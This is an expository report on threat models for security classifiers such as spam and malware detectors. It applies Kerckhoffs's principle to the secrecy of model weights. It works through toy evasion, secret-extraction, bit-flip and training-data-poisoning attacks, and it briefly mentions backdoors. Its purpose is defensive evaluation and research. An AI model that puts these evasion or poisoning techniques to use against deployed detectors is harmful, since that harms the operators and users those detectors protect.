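# White-box threat models for security classifiers and the argument from Kerckhoffs's principle

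## Classifiers that face attackers, and the terms of a threat model

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may sort photographs by kind of animal, or emails into spam and legitimate. Programmers can write the rules by hand, but in machine learning an algorithm derives them from examples. The algorithm takes a large collection of inputs labeled with their correct classes and adjusts a long list of numbers, the weights, so that the program's answers disagree with the labels as little as possible. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, write the result as $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the weights. The structure of $h$, called the architecture, determines how the weights are used in the calculation. Training changes $\theta$, but once the classifier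 is in use, $\theta$ normally stays fixed and only $x$ varies. Anyone with a copy of the architecture and the weights therefore has the whole classifier and can run it on their own computer.

Spam filters are the simplest example. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines two kinds, both of which add up the weights of the words and other features in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. Words found mostly in spam have positive weights, and words typical of legitimate mail have negative ones. In an invented example, "pills" weighs 2, "meeting" weighs −1, every other word weighs 0, and the threshold is 1.5. A message containing "pills" scores 2, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1, and the message gets through. The false-negative rate is the share of spam that gets through, and the false-positive rate is the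 share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

In this filter, a word's weight shows its effect. A neural network is harder to read because it stacks many layers of weighted sums with other operations between them, and the effect of changing one pixel or byte depends on the rest of the input. For a given input, the gradient with respect to the input gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as the input changes. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and follows this gradient to increase the error, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing both gradients, requires the weights.

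### Inputs from people who profit by mistakes

Someone who trains a classifier to sort holiday photographs can assume, usually without saying so, that the photographs would be the same whether or not the classifier existed, since nobody gains from its mistakes. Next summer's beaches will look much like last summer's, so the error rate on old photographs held back from training is a fair guide to the error rate on new ones.

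Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that essentially all data-mining algorithms rest on this assumption, and that it is far from true in spam filtering, fraud detection and intrusion detection. Spammers rewrite messages that get blocked. Early statistical filters did well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When the filters' makers caught up, spammers found other tricks. In 2005, for example, they moved their text into attached pictures, which filters that analysed only text could not read, as Biggio and Roli (2017) describe in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field.

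Dalvi and colleagues argued that in fields such as spam filtering, changes in the data depend on the classifier itself. Existing learning methods allowed for data that changes over time, but not for this dependence. When a filter improves, spammers change their messages to get past it. A filter's accuracy on last month's mail therefore measures its performance against spam written to beat last month's filter.

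They addressed this by modeling the situation as a game. The attacker may replace a malicious input $x$ with an altered version $x'$, at a cost $W(x, x')$, and gains $\Delta U$ if the classifier then lets it pass. A rational attacker looks for the lowest-cost alteration that changes the verdict, and makes it only if the cost is less than $\Delta U$. The cost matters because the altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose. A spammer's advertisement, for example, must stay readable enough to sell something. A classifier is security-relevant when its errors benefit someone who is trying to cause them. Detectors of malware, phishing pages and network intrusions are examples.

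### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. The standard illustration, which appears in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), adds a faint pattern of coloured noise, calculated to mislead the network, to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the network's answer changes to "gibbon".

The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong class $l$, find the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x + r) = l$, while every pixel of $x + r$ keeps a legal value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

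$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the model's error on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the input. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the error.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a single weighted sum, the simplest possible classifier, to explain why such small steps suffice. Suppose the input has $n$ parts and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can shift each part by $\epsilon$ in that direction, which moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. Each part changes by only $\epsilon$, but the change in the total grows with $n$, and an image has many pixels. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its ups and downs tend to cancel in the sum.

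In security, an adversarial example can usually differ noticeably from the original. The padded spam message containing "meeting" is an adversarial example even if nobody would mistake it for the original. Altered malware must preserve its malicious behaviour. Most work on images does require the change to be imperceptible, and readers often mistake this requirement for part of the definition.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

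A threat model specifies the attackers that a classifier is meant to be secure against. Without one, a claim that the classifier is secure is incomplete. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines a threat model as the conditions under which a defence is meant to be secure, together with the precise guarantee it offers. A threat model typically consists of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

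The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker may want to get malicious inputs past the classifier while the system otherwise runs normally, make the system useless to its legitimate users, or extract private information from it. An attacker with the first goal may need one particular wrong answer or accept any wrong answer. For a malware detector, the error of interest is generally a malicious program classified as benign, so a defender may reasonably ignore an attack that makes harmless programs look dangerous.

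Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, along with the ability to submit queries and see the answers. The main division is between the training stage and the deployment stage. Data poisoning is inserting or altering training examples so that the learned model serves the attacker. Evasion is altering an input to a finished model, and the altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Each capability also needs limits. In image research, the altered image must usually lie within $\epsilon$ of the original by some stated measure of distance. For malware, the natural limit is that the altered program must still run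 and do its damage.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a classifier. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four items: the training data, the features the classifier takes as input, the learning algorithm, and the trained weights.

- A white-box attacker knows all four in their account, and can compute gradients on the real model.
- A grey-box attacker knows some. In a typical case this attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but has neither the weights nor the training data, and so collects similar data and trains a substitute model to attack in place of the real one.
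- A black-box attacker does not know the weights and can at most query the system or study substitutes.

An attack built on a substitute and then used against the real model is a transfer attack.

Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker, at the bottom of the scale, knows what task the classifier performs and can guess from that roughly what data went into it and what kind of features matter. Attackers need some idea of the features because adding dead code to a virus, for example, achieves nothing if the detector analyzes only how programs behave when they run.

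The term "white-box" is also used loosely. Papernot and colleagues apply it to an attacker with some information about the model or its training data, while Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Carlini and colleagues mean complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and they insist that the attacker also knows the defence. An attacker who has the weights but runs a stock attack, unaware that the operator has added a protective step, is much weaker than one who designs an attack around that step, known as an adaptive attack. Below, a white-box attacker is one who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence.

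Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides of their game had complete information, though they granted that real players would have to guess. Lowd and Meek soon objected in *Adversarial Learning* that perfect knowledge of the classifier was an unrealistic assumption, and they studied how an attacker might learn enough about a filter to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defend the analysis as a way to test a system against the worst case rather than to predict what attackers will know.

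### Why a claim of robustness needs a threat model

Suppose a company claims that its malware detector is robust to adversarial examples but doesn't specify the attacker. If a researcher gets a malicious file past the detector, the company can reply that it never had such an attacker in mind. It can give the same reply to the next researcher, so no experiment could contradict the claim. If the company instead means that the detector is robust against every conceivable attacker, the claim is false before anyone runs a test, because a person who can overwrite the detector's weights can make it output anything. Carlini and colleagues describe both failures when they write that defence proposals without a threat model are "often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

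The difficulty shows up in the mathematics. A common measure of robustness is the model's average loss when the attacker does the worst that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $S(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker may submit in place of $x$. Carlini and colleagues include everything within a fixed distance of $x$ in this set, whereas a malware researcher would include every working program with the same harmful effect. The expression can't be evaluated until a threat model specifies $S(x)$.

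Even then the maximum is hard to find, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. Random failures at that rate might be tolerable in a photograph sorter, but the low rate does not make a malware detector safe, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random and can reuse a single reliable failure.

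Both defenders and critics must judge a defence by its stated threat model. If the defender claims that it withstands changes up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes does not disprove the claim. Carlini and colleagues consider such an attack worth publishing, since it may show that the claim has little practical value, but they do not count it as a refutation.

### Full knowledge, read-only access

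Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, define a threat model for classifiers that detect botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control, by the domain names those computers look up. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, including every model weight, and justify this by analogy with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. However, the attacker has read-only access, and so cannot change the deployed model, for instance by flipping bits of its weights in memory, or tamper with the training data. The attacker can influence a prediction only by changing the input.

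An attacker's knowledge and capability are separate assumptions, and a threat model can make one without the other. A criminal who buys a copy of a virus scanner can study every weight in it but still has no means of altering the copy on a victim's machine. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on messages labelled by volunteer Hotmail users, and they noted that some of those users might mislabel messages maliciously. Such a user would have a little control over the training data without needing to know any of the weights. Knowledge can still help an attacker write better inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that access to a model or its data, without any power to modify them, may be crucial for stronger attacks.

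Drichel and colleagues describe their white-box attacker as the strongest possible, but this is true only of the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who knew as much and could also write to the model's memory would be stronger. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, a successful bit-flip attack on such a classifier would not refute the robustness claim, however much it harmed the operator.

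## Theory: the argument from Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers

Drichel and colleagues base their analogy on a rule for army ciphers. A cipher turns a message into a cryptogram, which the correspondents can turn back using a shared key, such as a word or a number. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris (Petitcolas, 2023), listed six requirements for a cipher that would suit the French army. His article doesn't discuss machines that make decisions, so applying his rule to classifiers needs a separate argument.

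### From captured code books to open design

Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher that a few people devise for a brief exchange of letters from one that army commanders use among themselves for years. Many ingenious schemes are good enough for a brief exchange. Commanders, however, cannot change their arrangements whenever they please, and they should carry nothing that would help the enemy read an intercepted dispatch. His first requirement for a military cipher is that it be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need to be kept secret and must cause no harm if the enemy obtains it. The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it at will. The others concern the telegraph, portability and ease of use.

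Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of a system's tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and he expressly excluded the key. The French army of his day used a code dictionary, which he considered a problem even if no clerk took bribes. If many officers carry a copy, the enemy may capture one in any engagement, but if only the commanders in chief carry it, nobody else can write in cipher. For the same reason, he rejected an Austrian colonel's improved grille, a metal plate with holes through which the writer enters the letters, although it seemed unbreakable to him.

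*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) states the idea mathematically. It defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_m$, one for each key, together with the probability $p_i$ of choosing key $i$. To send a message $M$, the sender picks a key $i$ and transmits $E = T_i M$. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which key the sender picked.

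Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He replied that his definition of a secrecy system can cover an unknown design. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher a message is in, we can treat the type as part of the key. Keeping the type secret may add little, however. Three equally likely types add $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits, to the enemy's uncertainty, whereas the key of a cipher that permutes the alphabet has $\log_2 26!$, about 88 bits. Shannon also called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

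Computer security adopted a stronger form of the rule. Kerckhoffs required only that a design could survive capture, but Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that the design should not be secret. This "open design" principle was one of eight they gave for building mechanisms that control access to stored information. The mechanism should rely on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and not on the attacker's ignorance. Separating the mechanism from the keys lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it, and lets a sceptical customer check it before relying on it. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

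### Four premises

Written out for classifiers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Designs leak.
2. A leak cannot be undone.
3. The defender cannot see what the attacker knows.
4. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge also survives attackers who know less.

Therefore a defender should test a classifier against an attacker who knows everything about it, and should claim only the robustness that remains.

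A design is more likely to leak when more people hold a copy. A malware detector that runs on every customer's laptop is widely distributed, like the army's code dictionary, so Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about wide distribution applies to it directly. The remark does not apply directly to a classifier that runs only on its owner's servers. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a talk that applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning, Papernot (2018) argued that secrecy gains the defender little even there. An insider may leak the model. An attacker may also send it chosen inputs, record the outputs, and train a substitute that gives similar outputs. Attacks on the substitute often work on the original, because different models share many of their errors. The substitute may therefore help the attacker even if nobody leaks the model and its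 exact weights stay secret. Later sections cover how often outsiders have learned the insides of working classifiers.

Shannon's "in the long run" leaves open the possibility that a company that retrains its spam filter every week might make the weights out of date before anyone obtains them. Kerckhoffs met the same objection. Some of his contemporaries held that an order in wartime matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if the army can change the key. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. He thought changing keys was essential, but that an army that counted on doing so throughout a long campaign would be relying on a "deceptive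 advantage".

His reply applies only partly to classifiers. The owner of a classifier is better off in one respect, because stealing the filter today doesn't deliver messages it blocked in the past, whereas a stolen cipher key may open a whole archive of old dispatches. But this week's filter has usually learned from much the same data as last week's. An evasive message that an attacker computes on the old weights may therefore still work on the new ones, for the same reason that attacks computed on a substitute model can work on the target. Frequent retraining shortens the life of a leak only to the extent that the new model makes different mistakes.

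The same point applies to the premise that a leak cannot be undone. Neither a leaked key nor leaked weights can be taken back from an attacker, but a key is much easier to replace. Its owner generates a new one, and the old key becomes useless for future messages. The owner of a classifier must train a new model, check that it does not block too many legitimate inputs, and distribute it to every user, and the old attacks may still work on it. For classifiers, the premise should therefore be that a leak is slow and expensive to repair, and that the repair may not work.

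Defenders generally cannot see what an attacker knows, but this depends on how the attacker learns it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the proposal to record thefts of information reliably, instead of preventing them, to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still take the papers, but the owner can see the damage to the cabinet. Designers rarely relied on this in computers, they wrote, because copying usually does no physical damage and a clever intruder can erase the records. The same problem arises when an attacker steals a weights file or takes a detector apart at home. By contrast, someone who queries a server thousands of times may leave thousands of entries in its log. The defender may notice them, although an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts and weeks.

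Defenders who do not know what attackers know cannot check an assumption that attackers are unaware of something, although this does not show that attackers know everything. Shannon compared his assumption that the enemy knows the system to one in game theory, where the opponent "finds out" the strategy in play. Both assumptions specify exactly what the other side knows. A tester of classifiers needs a similarly precise assumption, because "what a typical attacker probably knows" is hard to turn into an experiment.

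The premise that surviving full knowledge means surviving less has a short proof. Let $A_{\text{full}}$ be the set of attacks open to someone who knows everything, and $A_{\text{part}}$ the set open to someone who knows less but has the same goal and the same powers. Anyone with full knowledge can ignore part of it, so $A_{\text{part}}$ lies inside $A_{\text{full}}$, and

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{part}}} \Pr[a \text{ succeeds}] \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{full}}} \Pr[a \text{ succeeds}].$$

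Carlini and colleagues state that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way round. Biggio and Roli likewise use an attack with perfect knowledge to set an upper bound on how far the classifier's performance can fall.

However, the inequality compares the best attack in each set, and a tester only runs particular attacks. Papernot described a case in which the order was reversed. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, can leave the model with gradients that no longer point towards inputs it gets wrong. Researchers call this gradient masking. Attacks that followed such a model's misleading gradients raised its error less than attacks computed on a different model and then transferred, so a tester with full access did worse than someone without the weights. The inequality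 still holds, because a competent attacker with full access could also have run the transfer attack. But a tester who gives an attack access to the weights can't conclude from this that they have tried the best attack.

The proof also works in only one direction. A classifier that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may still hold up against attackers who know less, though we cannot infer from the four premises how well. A pass-or-fail test gives the same mark to two detectors that a white-box attacker always defeats, even if one takes an hour to defeat and the other a minute, and a buyer might reasonably prefer the one that takes an hour. The premises therefore support testing against full knowledge and claiming no more than the result allows, but not discarding every defence that fails.

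### Are weights part of the design, or the key?

The four premises obscure a gap in the argument. Kerckhoffs and Shannon assumed that the enemy knew the system but not the key, whereas a white-box attacker usually knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle if the weights count as part of the system. If they count as the key, it is much harsher than any assumption cryptographers make, because no cipher protects a message from an enemy who holds the key.

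Formally, the weights resemble a key. The weights $\theta$ pick out one classifier $h_\theta$ from a family of functions, just as the key $i$ picks out the transformation $T_i$. An owner could publish the architecture and the training procedure, keep $\theta$ private, and claim to have fully followed Kerckhoffs's principle.

The resemblance weakens when we consider why a key provides secrecy in Shannon's theory. He insisted that a secrecy system is a set of many transformations, although the sender uses only one, because the secrecy comes entirely from the others the sender could have used. A system with a single key has no secrecy, because the enemy and the intended reader know the same things. Secrecy therefore depends on the range of keys the sender might have chosen and how much they differ from the enemy's point of view.

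A neural network with millions of weights has an enormous number of possible settings, but training does not choose among them at random. It looks for weights that do one job well on one body of data, and many different settings do that job in nearly the same way. Suppose a company trains a hundred versions of its malware detector and secretly installs one at random. If an altered file gets past ninety of them, an attacker who submits it has a 90% chance of success without knowing which version is running. With a good cipher, by contrast, a codebreaker who guesses nearly every digit of the key correctly should still recover nothing of the message.

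Many learning algorithms start from random numbers, which a defender might hope to keep secret. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observed that this secrecy helps only if the starting values make a real difference, since many of them may lead to the same decisions. They knew of no strong security guarantee from this kind of randomness.

A large number of possibilities does not protect a secret either. A cipher that permutes the alphabet has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, but Shannon estimated that about thirty letters of an intercepted English message are usually enough to leave only one reasonable solution, because English is so regular. A classifier's answers also carry information about its weights, and the owner cannot stop giving answers without switching the classifier off.

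I think Kerckhoffs's classification is the best guide to how he would have viewed a classifier's weights. The closest thing to them in his article is the code dictionary.

A code dictionary is bulky, takes a long time to compile, is shared by all its users, and is hard to replace if a copy is lost. Kerckhoffs counted it as part of the system, not as the key. He condemned it because it had to stay secret, and once many people carried copies, any battle could expose it. The weights of a distributed detector are likewise large, expensive to replace, and held by many people.

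Ciphers and classifiers also differ in who holds the secret. Saltzer and Schroeder compared access control to a guard at a door who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. A cipher is similar, since the intended reader has the key and the enemy does not. With a spam filter, neither honest senders nor spammers hold a secret, so the filter must tell them apart by what they send. Hiding the weights keeps them from both groups, but only spammers have a reason to look for them.

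The case for openness in cryptography depends on keeping a cipher's key separate from its design. Reviewers can study a published cipher without endangering anyone's messages because the users keep their keys secret. A classifier has no separate key, so if a company publishes its detector's weights, malware writers get the same file as reviewers and the company has no other secret to withhold.

### Secrets that a defender may keep

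Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small secret if the defender can justify it and it meets two conditions. The secret must be easily replaceable, so that an efficient procedure can generate a new one after a leak. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who may query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret. The first condition brings back Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that the correspondents can change the key at will. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget this requirement, although it matters to how the famous second requirement works in modern systems.

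The ban on an attacker learning anything is best read as a requirement that no attacker can extract anything useful with a feasible amount of work. Taken literally, the ban is too strict even for ciphers, because Shannon showed that an enemy with unlimited time can usually work out a finite key from enough intercepted text. He treated the amount of work this takes as a separate question, which he called practical secrecy.

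Weights meet both conditions poorly. Replacing them means retraining, at the cost already described, and the new weights may share the weaknesses of the old ones. Attackers can also learn about the weights from the classifier's answers. In the invented spam filter from before, "pills" weighs 2, "meeting" weighs −1, and the filter blocks any total above 1.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends "pills" and sees it blocked, then sends "pills meeting" and sees it pass. The attacker now knows that adding "meeting" can get an advertisement for pills past the filter. If the filter also reported its totals, the attacker could learn every weight by sending each word in the vocabulary as a separate message. The weights of a neural network are harder to recover, but the attacker rarely needs the exact weights, only a substitute model good enough for planning an attack.

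To show the difference between a good and a bad secret, Carlini and colleagues contrast two ways of adding randomness. In the bad one, the defender picks a random vector $r$ once and adds it to the network's output for every input. Suppose the network's true scores for some file are $z(x) = (2.0, -1.0)$, for "benign" and "malicious". The attacker knows the network and can compute these scores at home. The attacker then submits the file, receives $(2.3, -1.4)$, and subtracts:

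$$r = (2.3, -1.4) - (2.0, -1.0) = (0.3, -0.4).$$

One query reveals the whole secret, so the attacker also knows the output for every other input. The secret is easy to replace because the defender can draw a new $r$ instantly, but one query reveals each new value too.

Returning only the verdict instead of the score slows this attack but does not stop it. Suppose a detector blocks a file when $s(x) + r$ exceeds a threshold, where $s(x)$ is a score that the attacker can compute and $r$ is a fixed secret number between −1 and 1. An attacker who can make files with any desired score first submits one whose score equals the threshold, which the detector blocks only if $r$ is positive. The verdict halves the range of possible values of $r$, and each later query can halve it again. After ten queries, the range has shrunk from 2 to about 0.002.

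In the acceptable version, the defender draws a fresh secret $r$ for each prediction. The attacker can still subtract to find the $r$ behind the last answer, but this does not help predict the next one. The attacker may know the distribution of $r$, just as Shannon's enemy knows the probability of every key. Carlini and colleagues conclude that this version follows Kerckhoffs's principle.

A legitimate secret may still protect very little. Suppose the spam filter adds a new random number, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, to each message's score. The plain "pills" message, with a score of 2, is then blocked only when the random number exceeds −0.5, which happens 75 per cent of the time. A spammer who sends it ten times has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one copy through, since $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1 and the chance of a block to 25 per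 cent. If "agenda" also weighs −1, adding both words lowers the score to 0, and no random number in the range can raise it above the threshold of 1.5. The attacker doesn't need to know the random numbers in advance, only to choose an input that gets through for most or all of them.

The two conditions therefore determine what a defender may assume the attacker doesn't know, but experiments are needed to show how much the secret helps. A small, replaceable key that changes how a classifier reads its input is more ambitious than random noise, and Gmail's file-type classifier, discussed below, uses such a key.

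### How much ignorance to assume

Before white-box testing became the usual standard for defences, researchers on spam and intrusion detection drew a milder lesson from Kerckhoffs's principle. Huang and colleagues, who extended a classification of attacks that Barreno and colleagues began in 2006, took the principle to mean that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and that designers should assume as little as possible about what will stay hidden. They also warned that a threat model may be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker the algorithm, the features and all the data, which are enough to reconstruct the classifier exactly. They advised designers to ask what a realistic attacker could know and to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps the attacker.

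Their advice differs by component. Designers should assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that attackers know the cipher. The choice of features may stay secret if it is unusual, but many tasks have standard features, and an attacker can often approximate special features with simpler ones. Training data is the most plausible secret because organisations often protect their users' data anyway, but spammers know some of a spam filter's training data because they wrote it.

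They applied this to SpamBayes, a spam filter whose source code was public, by varying what the attacker knew about the victim's mail. These were poisoning attacks, but the method would also suit evasion. An attacker who knew only the victim's language could send messages containing its whole dictionary and make the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. An attacker who knew more about which words people use in email could do at least as much harm with a smaller dictionary. In a parallel study of a detector for abnormal network traffic, they included an attacker who knew all future traffic on every link. They acknowledged that nobody could know this, and used the case to find the limits of the attack.

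Biggio and Roli keep this graded approach in their scale from white-box to black-box attackers. Carlini and colleagues also allow for attackers who cannot see the weights, but hold that even then nobody should assume that the defence algorithm will stay secret. Biggio and Roli treat weaker attackers as scenarios worth measuring in their own right, whereas the guide by Carlini and colleagues covers only white-box evaluation. They grant that a defence for a particular spam filter, whose attackers cannot reach the model, calls for a different evaluation, but they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

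Testing a detector against attackers with different levels of knowledge tells an operator more than testing it at one level, provided that white-box access is included. Suppose a detector stops 95 per cent of attacks from outsiders but only 10 per cent from someone with the weights. It is useful as long as the weights stay private, and its owner should know how much depends on that. An owner who had only the first figure would not learn this until after a leak, and one who had only the second might discard a useful detector.

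None of this requires the owner to publish anything. Kerckhoffs's second requirement is that a design must stay secure if it falls into enemy hands, and an army can meet it while keeping its cipher machines in a safe. Kerckhoffs did go further, urging the war ministry to accept only a method that the military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. This was partly because he thought officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the mistakes that give keys away. He also gave an example of how weak an unexamined cipher could be. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away, and a staff officer, who was the minister's son, read it within hours without the key.

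Kerckhoffs also did not claim that secrecy adds nothing. He concluded that the value of a war cipher is inversely proportional to the secrecy it requires, according to a passage quoted in conference slides by ARCSI, a French association of reservists in ciphers and information security. This criticises designs that need secrecy, but a design that does not need it may still benefit from it. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point in a footnote to their own principle. They wrote that people used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but that some would keep the design secret anyway because this makes breaking in harder and especially increases the risk of detection. They also described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Even Papernot, who argued for open design, called the benefits of concealment limited, which leaves room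 for some benefit. How large the benefits are for real classifiers is an empirical question, and this report covers the relevant surveys and incident records later.

A company that sells a malware detector can therefore keep the detector's weights private and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. It can give the weights to testers it hires, let them attack the detector with full knowledge of how it works, and advertise only the robustness that the detector shows against those attacks.

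## Theory: what a read-only attacker with full knowledge can do

Testers who have a detector's weights still need to know which attacks are valid. For example, a detector might count $a$, the number of suspicious operations in a program, such as encrypting a user's documents, and $b$, the number of ordinary ones, such as opening a window. Its score is $2a - b$, and it flags any program that scores at least 3. Ransomware with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ scores 5, so the detector flags it. The attacker who wrote the ransomware has read the detector's code and knows all of this. This attacker needs the three suspicious operations but can add ordinary ones.

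If there is room to add only one, $b$ rises to 2 and the score falls to 4, which is still high enough for the detector to flag the program. If there is room for three, $b$ rises to 4, the score falls to 2, and the detector no longer flags the ransomware. The author knows the same things in both cases but can make more changes in the second.

### Inputs, weights and training data

The detector's two weights and its threshold make up $\theta = (2, -1, 3)$. From here on, $A(x)$ replaces $S(x)$ as the name for the set of inputs that the attacker can submit in place of $x$. Let the loss $L$ be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. For an attacker who can change only the input, the worst-case loss given earlier is then

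$$R_{\text{input}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

The worst-case loss is the share of inputs for which some permitted change causes an error. Suppose half of all ransomware looks like $(3, 1)$ and half like $(2, 1)$, which scores exactly 3. Without an attack, the detector catches everything. If ransomware authors can add one ordinary operation, $(2, 1)$ becomes $(2, 2)$, scores 2 and gets through, but $(3, 1)$ is still caught, so the worst-case loss is 0.5. If they can add three, both kinds get through and the loss is 1.

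The average applies when the attacker's starting program is picked at random. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a threat model should say whether the attacker chooses the starting point. An attacker who can choose would always start with $(2, 1)$ and succeed every time with one extra operation. For that attacker, the maximum over starting points should replace the average.

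An attacker who can also alter the stored weights has a second set to choose from. Let $B(\theta)$ contain every setting of the weights that the attacker can reach, including the original one:

$$R_{\text{weights}} = \max_{\theta' \in B(\theta)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

The new maximum stands outside the average because the attacker alters the memory once, and the same altered model then processes every later input. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines such a set of alterations by letting the attacker change at most $m$ of the model's numbers and at most $n$ bits in each. The problem is to decide whether the model classifies every input in a region correctly under every permitted combination of flips. When $m$ and $n$ are zero, this is ordinary robustness to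 changed inputs. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently.

The altered weights differ from the originals by only a few bits, but their values can be far from the original values. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, one flip turns a weight of 85 into −43. In the ransomware example, the weight on $a$ is 2, or 10 in binary, and flipping the first digit makes it 0. The score of the unchanged ransomware becomes $0 \times 3 - 1 = -1$, and it gets through. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) instead considers an attacker who shifts inputs and weights together, each by a small bounded amount.

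An attacker may instead tamper with the training data $D$. If $M$ is the training procedure and $T(D)$ is the set of data sets that the attacker can bring about, then

$$R_{\text{data}} = \max_{D' \in T(D)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_{M(D')}(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of $T(D)$. In the bounded version, the attacker may alter up to $n$ training examples, each by a limited amount. In the unbounded version, the attacker may replace up to $n$ examples with entirely different ones. The attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the weights at every step of training, but can influence the model only through these changes to the data.

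Suppose the maker of the ransomware detector sets the threshold one point above the highest score of any harmless program in the training data. That score is 2, so the threshold is 3. The attacker replaces one of those harmless programs with another, with $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, which scores 5. The threshold rises to 6, and the unchanged ransomware, which scores 5, goes undetected. The attacker does not need a false label, because the new program is harmless.

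A backdoor uses both maxima in this formula. The attacker plants the hidden behaviour through $D'$ and later sets it off by putting the trigger in $x'$.

### How knowledge affects the search

None of these formulas has a term for what the attacker knows. The maximum over $A(x)$ is the same whether or not anyone can find the input that reaches it, but an attacker's knowledge determines how close they come to that maximum.

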